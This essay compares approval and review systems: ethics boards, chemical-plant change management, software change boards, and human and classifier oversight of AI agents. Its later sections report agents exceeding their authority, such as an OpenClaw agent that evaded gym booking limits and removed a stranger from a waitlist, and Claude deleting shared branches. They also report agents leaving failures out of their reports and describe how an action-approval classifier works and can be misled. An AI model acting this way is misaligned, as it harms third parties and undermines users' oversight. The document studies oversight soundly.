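Jacobson, Gewurtz and Haydon (2007), in *Ethical Review of Interpretive Research*, trace the conflict to forms designed for biomedical experiments, in which researchers fix a hypothesis and a procedure in advance. In a drug trial, the procedure can injure someone. Talking to a patient on the ward seldom does, and any harm is more likely to come from a promise the researcher could not keep or a published account in which the patient recognises herself. There is little research on how often such harms occur, and boards without this evidence tend to assume the worst. They also rarely find out whether their earlier decisions were right, so their mistakes go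 uncorrected.

In Britain, Stevenson, Gibson and colleagues criticise what they call "pre-dictive" ethics in *Reconsidering ‘ethics’ and ‘quality’ in healthcare research* (2015). This is an approach in which the researcher identifies and solves the ethical problems before the work begins, and the hyphen suggests both defining in advance and dictating. They prefer an "iterative" ethics, in which approval is only the first step and the researcher expects new problems to emerge. They also point out that an ethnographer cannot get fully informed consent from everyone she meets, which on a hospital ward would include every porter, visitor and visiting surgeon.

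Both papers are by researchers who think ethics review poorly suits work like theirs, and Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common the problems are. Stevenson and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Dingwall, who says that research in the humanities and social sciences can cause at most minor, reversible distress or some damage to reputation. That understates the risk, since a patient who tells the anthropologist that she hid an illness to get into a trial could lose her place in it. The Common Rule is more cautious and exempts interview studies from most requirements if the records do not identify anyone, or if disclosure would not expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, jobs, education or reputation. Sensitive, identifiable records need at least a limited review of how the researcher will protect them.

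The boundary can still look arbitrary. Journalism and oral history that focus on the particular people interviewed do not count as research under the Common Rule, so a reporter could spend a year on the same ward without applying to an ethics board.

### Approving how a researcher will respond

Some boards approve such work without making researchers invent a plan. Harvard Catalyst's *Ethnography Guidance for Institutional Review Boards (IRBs)* advises boards to accept an estimated number of participants, the general topics, and the main questions the researcher expects to ask. These details matter most for sensitive topics, where the board needs to judge the risk. Instead of listing participants' names, the researcher explains how she will introduce herself and when she will ask permission.

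The board is then judging how the anthropologist would handle typical situations. She might write that she will get written consent from the patients she follows from day to day, and that when a relative joins a conversation she will say who she is and offer to put her notebook away. Harvard Catalyst makes a similar distinction between primary subjects, whose written consent a board may require, and people who happen to be there. The board can judge whether her way of dealing with relatives is decent even though it can't foresee when one will appear.

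Tolich and Fitzgerald, cited by Jacobson and colleagues, proposed four questions for this kind of review: what the project is about, what ethical issues the researcher thinks it raises, how she plans to address them, and what contingencies are in place if the project changes its focus after approval. An ethnographer can answer all four honestly before she starts, even though she could not honestly provide an interview schedule at that stage.

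The researcher asks for consent again as the study develops instead of relying on one signature. Harvard Catalyst wants proposals to describe how she will obtain consent "on a continuing basis". A patient who agreed to talk about a drug trial has not agreed to talk about her marriage, so the anthropologist asks again if their conversations turn to it. This gives part of the decision to the person who bears the risk and who knows things about it that the board does not. However, asking again protects the patient less if she has come to think of the anthropologist as a friend and finds it awkward to refuse.

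Jacobson and colleagues go further and propose dividing the review between two bodies. A member of the ethics board would read a short narrative of the project and let it begin unless something alarming stood out. The researcher would promise to return to the board if the focus changed drastically or a serious problem arose. She would also join a group that met at least monthly and included other researchers, someone from an ethics board or an ethicist, and people who had been research participants. If her question was shifting, the group would help her decide whether she needed to discuss consent again or report back to the board.

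The group would understand the researcher's method and see problems while they were still small. But it would hear mainly what she chose to share, and colleagues who need her goodwill when their own projects come up may not press her hard. Jacobson and colleagues propose the scheme but have no results from it.

Lederman's more modest remedies are subcommittees of ethnographers to review ethnographic proposals, and standard wording that board members learn to recognise, as they already do for brain-scanning studies. During her first term on the Princeton panel, in the 1980s, she wrote a memo explaining ethnography to the other members, but it had no lasting effect and she had to keep repeating the explanation. Standard wording would save that effort, though it suits brain scans better than ethnography, because two scanning studies may follow the same safety procedure, while a year of fieldwork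 on a lung ward has little in common with a year in a fishing village.

### Broad consent

People sometimes approve research that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the laboratory wants to freeze the blood left over from the compound trial, with the patients' identities attached, in case it proves useful later, but can't describe the future studies. Under broad consent, a patient agrees once to storage and to later research of a general kind. The Common Rule allows this only for storing and reusing identifiable information and samples, so patients can't give broad consent to take future drugs.

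Researchers who ask a patient to let them use her blood in future studies must tell her what types of research may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the studies that later take place. They must also tell her whether the laboratory might share the blood, what kinds of institution might use it, and for how long, which can be indefinitely. Unless they intend to tell her about each study, they must warn her that they won't, and that she might have refused some of them. If she declines, an ethics board cannot later waive the need for her consent and let researchers use the identifiable sample.

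A donor who gives broad consent is in effect approving a range of research instead of a specific plan, and how well this protects her depends on how that range is defined. Consent to "research on lung disease" would exclude a study of criminal behaviour, but consent to "medical research" might not. Under the exemption written for broad consent, a board still checks that each new study falls within what the donors agreed to, so someone other than the researcher interprets the wording.

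The arrangement is tolerable partly because the patient's blood has already been drawn, so the physical risk is over. The main remaining risks are a loss of privacy and the use of her blood for a purpose she dislikes. She can withdraw later, but that won't undo what researchers have learned from finished studies. The laboratory can also bypass broad consent by removing the identifiers. It may then use the blood in other studies without asking her again, provided the original consent form mentioned the possibility.

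### Whether review protects anyone

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO's investigators sent three commercial ethics boards a plan to test a fictitious medical device. Kutz told Congress that doctors would supposedly implant the device in women after surgery to help them heal, and that the investigators had designed it to match the FDA's published examples of devices with significant risk. They also forged a researcher's CV and medical licence.

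One board approved the study by seven votes to none, after asking for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could follow. In its minutes, the board described the device as "probably very safe". It had accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance, and had concluded that the device needed no risk assessment. The two other boards refused to approve the study. A member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and an employee of the other called it "junk".

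The investigators had picked boards with light paperwork, so the result can't be used to estimate how often boards approve bad studies. It is more useful as a comparison of review methods. None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. The boards that refused had asked for things that were hard to fake, such as a diagram of the surgeon's incisions and the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The investigators lacked the expertise to produce these and gave up. The board that approved the plan had dealt with the wording of the consent form, which the investigators could easily fix with information from the internet.

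In an investigation, the U.S. Government Accountability Office set up a fake ethics board with a website and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real research company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The company wasn't using federal money or a product the FDA regulates, so the fake board could have let the surgery begin without registering with any federal agency.

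Fourteen years later, GAO found that the government did not know how well the real boards worked. The country had about 2,300 boards. Since 2010, the FDA had inspected an average of 133 a year, and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections an average of seven, or less than 1% of those it oversees. The inspectors checked whether boards followed the regulations. Neither agency had assessed whether the boards' reviews protected the people in the studies, although official bodies had been recommending similar assessments since 1998.

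Ethics boards are hard to evaluate partly because nobody has a validated measure of how well they protect patients. A patient's safety also depends on the sponsor, the doctors and the hospital, so neither an injury nor a safe trial shows how well the board did its job. Officials thought a national database of injuries and other adverse events might allow comparisons between boards, but they dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that it would give valid results. A board that reviews cancer drugs would presumably look worse in such a database than one that reviews questionnaires, however careful it was.

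Even basic counts of the studies each board reviews are unreliable. One organisation with eight boards reported the combined total for all eight as the figure for each board. In May 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation for more accurate counts as open. The health department agreed to look for measures of effectiveness, and its advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP (2023), has since approved a recommendation on the subject.

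One method experts suggested to GAO is to send boards mock proposals with known ethical faults and see whether they find them. The proposal for the imaginary device was in effect one such test. Repeating the test across many boards would show how often they catch a bad study, and adding mock proposals with no faults could show how often they obstruct a good one. The results would not show how many people the boards keep from harm, but they would provide much more information than anyone has now.

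### Reading what an agent did

Researchers have begun to run tests of this kind on people who supervise AI agents. A supervisor can read the agent's plan before it starts and its report when it finishes. The trace, a running record of the agent's actions and its stated reasons for them, covers the work in between. Like an ethnographer's proposal, the plan leaves out many of the choices that matter, because they come up only during the work.

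*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, they ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or read the trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also tended to assume that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. No one had thought to put either point in the plan.

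A trace can also be wrong. In another task, a participant believed from the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

For the next study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longest with the checklist. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations also suggest that the kind of summary mattered. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

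Process checks in general have a serious problem, because a sensible method can still produce a wrong answer if one step goes wrong, and an outline of the method does not show the faulty step. The agent that measured a single fruit fly made this kind of error.

The last study compared the ordinary trace with a new display that combined the checklist, the assumptions and links to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. They took about 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, however, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

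With only twelve participants, the study cannot rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and its estimate for confidence is imprecise. Participants were allowed to use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday use. The new display may also have encouraged false confidence, because it showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. It made the signal easier to read but left it partly in the proposer's control.

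Another option is to have a second AI system look for the decisions that a person ought to check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models in this role. In one experiment, they altered working programs so that the code no longer matched its documentation but still passed all existing tests. For example, an altered program might score answers by similar meaning when its documentation calls for an exact match. Another experiment used 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. They gave the monitoring model only the part of each session before the objection, and it had to identify the disputed decision and the evidence for it.

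The monitors usually did better when ordinary software first sorted the record, grouping each request with the actions and replies that followed and keeping links to the original text. But on the real sessions, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. Those sessions may also overstate the monitors' performance, because users can object only to decisions they have noticed. Still, such a monitor addresses a weakness in the oversight of ethnographers, who mostly decide for themselves when a change is big enough to report.

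### What agents leave out of their reports

Someone with only ten minutes will probably read the agent's own report and skip the trace. In the first Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw several participants concentrate on the final answer, or look further only when something in it seemed wrong. People who review this way can be misled by a report that exaggerates. If an agent reports a much better way to schedule a hospital's operating theatres, an approver can test the claim against a good schedule, but there is usually no such comparison for a novel strategy.

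Omissions are harder to spot than exaggerations because the reader has no claim to test. An agent might fail to find a file it needs, work around the gap and report only that the job is done. One participant in the second study ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two summaries conveyed only confidence. The threat of sanctions helps keep scientists honest about such problems but works poorly on agents, so an agent's owner has to get the information some other way.

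A missing file normally leaves an error message in the trace, which software can compare with the report, but a search the agent never made leaves no error message. In the last study, every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One pointed out that a person could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete.

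## What reviewers catch when they sign off on changes

Engineers who approve changes to a working system often learn within hours whether they were right, because a bad change can halt a production line or block card payments. Ethics boards seldom learn this about their own decisions. Engineers can also compare a proposed change with the running system, which gives them more to go on than a description of work that nobody has tried. Even so, it is hard to say how many bad changes they stop.

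### Changing a chemical plant

Suppose a manufacturer begins making the lung compound in bulk with a flammable solvent, and an engineer wants to run the reactor hotter to improve the yield. If the plant is in the US and holds enough of a dangerous chemical, she must first go through a procedure that the industry calls management of change. The rule is in paragraph (l) of the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119).

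The employer must have written procedures for addressing five points before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. For the reactor, these would be the technical basis for running it hotter, the effect on safety and health, the changes to the operating instructions, how long the new setting will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before the process restarts and update the plant's safety documents.

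The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can swap a worn valve for another of the same specification without a review, but a valve made of a different steel than specified would need a review.

Guidance attached to the rule suggests fitting the review to the change. For a minor, well-understood change, one authorised person with a checklist may be enough. A complex change may need a formal hazard study and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The guidance warns especially about temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes. A hose that a crew runs around a broken pipe for the weekend might still be there a year later. Employers should therefore set a time limit on temporary changes and make sure somebody restores the original design.

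Review only helps if someone recognises that a change is being made. ISHN's *Managing process changes*, a trade press article, cites the federal workplace safety regulator's list of areas where plants commonly break the rule, which includes changes to equipment design, changes to operating procedures, and regular maintenance and repair.

A reviewer can question the engineer's technical basis because the plant must already have data on how its chemicals react and a record of the process's safe temperatures and pressures. An AI agent's novel strategy may come with no such data. If reviewers asked for the strategy's technical basis, they would probably get an explanation written by the agent itself.

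### Boards for changes to software

In computing, the equivalent reviewer is often a change advisory board, which approves changes before they reach the live system. The Government of British Columbia's *Change Management* recommends one board for normal and standard changes and a smaller one, usually drawn from the same people, for emergencies. These boards also help organisations meet a common regulatory requirement called segregation of duties, which requires someone other than the author to approve each change.

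In 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published *Implementing Technology Change*, a review of these practices. It covered more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. King, in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, reports an average of 35,000 changes per firm, nearly a hundred a day.

Most changes went well. According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of changes led to an incident, or more than 13,767 incidents in total, and 14% of those incidents affected customers. Major changes led to an incident 3.8% of the time. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity.

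The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) notes that in some firms the board had not rejected a single change. Most firms had told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess risks and approve major changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks they were probably overconfident, since the regulator's wider findings did not support their view.

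The FCA doubted that the boards gave much assurance and suggested that they worked more like flight control. A board working this way may prevent a failure without rejecting anything, for example by moving a change from Friday to Sunday because another team will be working on the same database on Friday. A team may also fix a weak proposal before the meeting because it expects awkward questions, and a count of rejections would not include that.

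The failure rates are not conclusive either. Participants in the FCA's workshops said major changes fail more often because they are complex and hard to break into smaller pieces, so the 3.8% rate may be due more to the changes themselves than to the boards. Emergency changes, which can go ahead without the usual checks, led to an incident only 1.5% of the time. The FCA thought engineers might be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident might already have been open. If one was, firms may not have logged a failed repair as a new incident.

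### Approval rate and catch rate

A reviewer's approval rate is the share of all requests they approve, and their catch rate is the share of harmful requests they stop. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, though people often treat it as proof. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 97%.

Take 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests stopped |
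|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the harmful ones | 97% | 30 of 30 |
| Rejects 30 requests at random | 97% | About 1 of 30 |
| Approves everything | 100% | None |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one is perfect and the other contributes almost nothing. In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects,

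approval rate = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f.

Someone who knows only the approval rate cannot work out c. Even if they also knew b, they would still need f.

The FCA's figures show how wide the uncertainty can be. Suppose boards reviewed 1,000 major changes and approved 900, and 3.8% of those, about 34, caused an incident. If none of the 100 rejected changes would have failed, the boards caught nothing. If all 100 would have failed, they caught 100 out of 134, or about 75%. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities. The catch rate is clear only for boards that rejected nothing, and it is zero if any change they approved caused harm.

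### Approval from outside the team

*State of DevOps 2019*, by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, compares organisations that use boards with organisations that do not. It was published by DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software, and draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals.

DORA's researchers asked whether requiring an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes was associated with fewer failed changes, and found no evidence that it was. Respondents from organisations with this requirement were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed, so waiting for a board would lower a team's score even if the board were good at preventing failures.

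DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in larger, rarer batches. If each change has a 1.6% chance of causing an incident, independently of the others, a release of twenty has a chance of

1 − 0.984²⁰ ≈ 0.28

of causing at least one. Bundling does not by itself produce more faults, since the same twenty changes released one at a time would contain the same number on average. But changes can interfere with one another, and twenty of them make 190 possible pairs. When something breaks, the engineers also have twenty suspects instead of one. A reviewer faces a similar problem, with twenty changes to understand in one sitting.

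DORA's guidance on approving changes also warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. It recommends that another member of the team review each change, and that automated tests run as soon as the code is written. Software can also enforce simple thresholds, such as by blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, regardless of who approved it. Boards would stop judging individual changes and instead coordinate teams and decide larger trade-offs, such as whether to release early at some risk to the business.

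These findings are correlations. Organisations with old and fragile systems may be the most likely to set up a board, and they would have more failures with or without it. DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, which could make a helpful board look useless. Forsgren, Humble and Gene Kim, in an earlier book, called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", but survey data of this kind cannot support so strong a conclusion. *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021) quotes their claim with approval.

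In the FCA's data, firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, which is consistent with part of DORA's account. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old also had fewer incidents, so formality is not always a handicap. However, governance covers much more than a board, and better-run firms may simply have older arrangements.

Automated tests can check thousands of changes, but only for failures that somebody thought to test for, so they suit a routine change to a payment system better than a plan whose possible outcomes nobody can list.

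### One dangerous command

Measuring a catch rate directly requires planting requests known to be bad, as the GAO's investigators did with their imaginary medical device. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test of this kind, which Anthropic ran on people who approve a programming agent's actions.

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before many actions, such as running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, which could happen whether or not they review them carefully.

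Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks actions, makes most of the approval decisions.

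The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. A second reviewer adds little when the first has already caught nearly everything the second notices.

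The testers also caught less as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is habit, since a person who has approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different. The drop is large, though sessions that ran past 50 requests may have differed from shorter ones in other ways.

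The study may understate how well people do in practice, because a developer working on her own code has more to lose than a paid tester and may recognise the name of a database she must not delete. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, as it was announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual users and small teams. Its announcement gives no figure for how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands during the study, and a classifier that blocked nearly everything would also catch most dangerous commands.

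*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account from Anthropic, reports that the classifier of the time wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 actions from employees' sessions. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier with that false-alarm rate and the later catch rate would stop about nine of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. These false alarms are tolerable because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task, and the user may not notice. If the agent is blocked three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

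The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's finding but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Another limitation is that an AI model did the grading.

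Many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command. Asking for approval too often can therefore lead users to stop reviewing entirely.

### What the classifier sees

Auto mode allows some actions without running the classifier, such as reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can review and undo the edits. For most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. It reasons at greater length only if that judgement is "block", and then decides whether to confirm the block.

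In its earlier account, Anthropic reported testing both steps on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The quick judgement alone missed 6.6% of them but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The longer reasoning cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

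The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and found that adding this material back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Plausible reasoning had also misled the people who supervised Magentic-UI. But the restriction also means that if an agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

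In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the version history on the shared server, which the user had not mentioned. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

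Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the change. The second test included attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to the examples it had studied.

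For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. This advice makes sense only if the review differs from the one in the experiment. A hospital's database manager can look up what each command would delete if she gets two requests a week, but if she gets two hundred a day, she will probably do no better than the testers.

### Rejecting a plan

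Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, perhaps because plans arrive less often and contain more to disagree with.

A 39% rejection rate does not show that users catch 39% of dangerous plans, or any other particular share. A user might reject a plan because it takes too long, uses an unfamiliar tool or doesn't match what she wanted, and a plan can have any of these faults without being dangerous. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would stop about 39% of the harmful ones, along with about 39% of the good ones. To measure what share of dangerous plans users catch, researchers would have to plant dangerous plans among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did with commands.

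A plan may omit the detail that makes it dangerous. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). Claude found branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A plan that listed "delete old branches" as a step would have looked harmless to her.

### From the approved plan to the work

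Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what an agent does. In the fruit-fly analysis, someone could have approved a good plan and still received an answer based on one fly. Agents also revise their plans when they run into errors or missing information, so the plan a person approved may no longer describe the work an hour later.

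For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used programming agents in their jobs. Several judged an agent's work largely by how good its plan was, assuming the agent had followed it. One looked at the plan and the result and said of the steps, "I don't care what it does in between." The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they mostly gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

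Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when agents handled shorter tasks than they do now. The habit is probably riskier with longer tasks, because an agent has more chances to depart from the plan before anyone looks.

Many of the developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. DORA's remedy is similar, but it was meant for code written by people. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the tests will pass. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people would have to take full responsibility for the tests before they could safely stop reading the code. An agent asked to fix one fault may also alter other parts of the program, so some developers felt they had to review everything again after each fix.

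A more detailed plan leaves the agent less room to go astray but takes more work to write. The researchers in the fruit-fly laboratory argued about how much of the method to give the agent in advance. If they gave it too little, it might choose a method that no biologist would accept, but if they gave it too much, they would have done the science themselves and left the agent only to assemble the pieces. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, though detailed ones cost more to run. The choice is even harder for a novel strategy, because an approver who could specify every step would not need the agent to find the strategy.

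An approver can sometimes check the work without following the method. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, something had already gone wrong, whatever method the agent was using.

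The check takes seconds and relies on a fact about flies that the agent cannot change. It would miss some errors, including the shift of every label by one video frame, because the legs would still alternate. But this kind of check could work even when the approver does not understand the strategy. For example, an approver who cannot follow the reasoning behind a new schedule for a hospital's operating theatres can still check that it never puts one surgeon in two rooms at once.

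Chemical plants review a significant change to a process twice, first as the engineer's proposal and again as what the builders installed. Before dangerous chemicals enter the changed process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design specifications, that adequate procedures are in place and that every operator has been trained. A programming agent's work can wait for a similar inspection, since nobody has to use the code until a person or a test has compared it with the plan. An agent that sends messages or moves money as it works leaves no time for this inspection, so the money may be gone before anyone compares the agent's actions with the plan.

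## Reversibility as a condition of approval

An approver who can undo a failed plan has less need to predict its outcome. They may not even need to understand the plan, as long as somebody can recognise a bad result and restore what was there before. Reversibility is therefore an obvious condition to set for AI agents whose strategies nobody can follow. Its value depends on what the approver will learn after approving the plan, and how soon.

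### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, put a value on reversibility. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of natural land, and Henry considered whether to destroy public forests for a ring road around Paris. Because a destroyed forest can't be recovered, keeping it for now has a value of its own if the city will know more next year, when it can still build the road. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

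Suppose a plan gains 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 20. Its expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so an approver who has to decide once and for all should refuse. But if the approver will find out next year which result to expect, they can wait and go ahead only if the news is good. That is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, ignoring any cost of the delay. The difference between this and the best the approver could do without the news, which is to refuse and get 0, is what economists call the quasi-option value.

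Waiting can also be better than approving a plan that looks good. If the same plan had a 0.7 chance of success, its expected value would be +1, and an approver who looked only at that figure would approve it. Waiting for the news before deciding would have an expected value of +7.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument and show when waiting is a mistake. Acting now may bring an immediate benefit, B, that the approver gives up by waiting. If p is the probability of success and L the loss from failure, the approver should act at once when

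B > (1 − p)L.

In the first example, B would have to exceed 8. The size of the eventual gain doesn't matter here, because the approver gets it either way. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as a reduction in the benefits that the decision-maker weighs against the costs, not as a reason to avoid all irreversible actions.

The OECD lists three conditions under which keeping an option open has value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that the option can't be worth more than the information. A board that postpones a plan "until we know more" therefore gains nothing if nobody is going to learn more. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognised, but it can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits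 in one period for benefits in another.

### Acting and taking it back

Waiting helps if the information will arrive whether or not the plan goes ahead. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases where people can learn only by going ahead. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are different. Biologists, for example, can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting down the forest.

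In exploratory work, as with the oil well, acting is often the only way to learn what will happen. Nobody can learn what the lung compound does in patients without giving it to one, and an agent's new way of scheduling operating theatres may look fine in a simulation but fail when surgeons start swapping shifts. In such cases, the argument for doing at least a little is stronger, and the approver wants an action that is both informative and reversible.

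Take the first plan again, but suppose that someone can undo a bad result at a cost of 3. The value becomes

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8,

and the approver should now say yes. This is less than the 6 from waiting, because the approver sometimes pays for a reversal. But if waiting costs more than 1.2, acting and sometimes undoing is the better choice even when the information would have arrived by itself.

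That calculation assumes that somebody notices every bad result in time. If d is the share they notice, the value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × [3d + 20(1 − d)] = 6.8d − 2.

If they notice half, the plan is worth 1.4. If they notice less than about 29%, its value is negative and the approver should refuse it again.

Understanding matters here too, because it affects d. The shifted labels in the fruit-fly laboratory would have been easy to delete, but only after somebody had noticed them. Someone has to know what failure would look like, even though the approver doesn't have to foresee how a novel strategy will turn out.

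An approver can also be too quick to reverse. Undoing a good result loses the gain of 10 plus another 3. If the approver catches half the bad results but also mistakenly reverses about 18% of the good ones, those mistakes cancel out the 1.4.

### What undoing requires

The figure of 3 applies only if the action can be undone, which depends on what "irreversible" means. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A patient who waits an extra hour never gets the hour back. This sense is useless to an approver, since it would make every action irreversible.

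*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers a more practical definition in its classification of what AI agents do with their tools. It calls an action exactly restorable if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent or whoever it acts for already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

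Suppose an agent reschedules next week's surgeries at a hospital, which has a copy of last night's schedule. If only the theatre manager can edit the published schedule, the agent lacks the authority to restore the old one. And if forty patients have received their new times by text message, restoring the old schedule will not undo the arrangements some of them will already have made to take time off work.

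In August 2026, Australian news reports described an agent that failed the requirement of authority. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, a man the press called Andrew used OpenClaw, software that runs an AI model as a personal assistant, to book his gym classes. The agent got around the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking system did not stop customers from cancelling each other's places, and the agent removed a stranger from the list. It wrote, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," and added that Andrew had moved from fourth to third.

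Andrew asked the agent to put the stranger back on the list. It went through the system's permissions to explain why it couldn't. The flaw let it remove other people but not add them. The gym's staff could presumably have repaired the list in a minute, so the harm was reversible, but not by the agent that had caused it.

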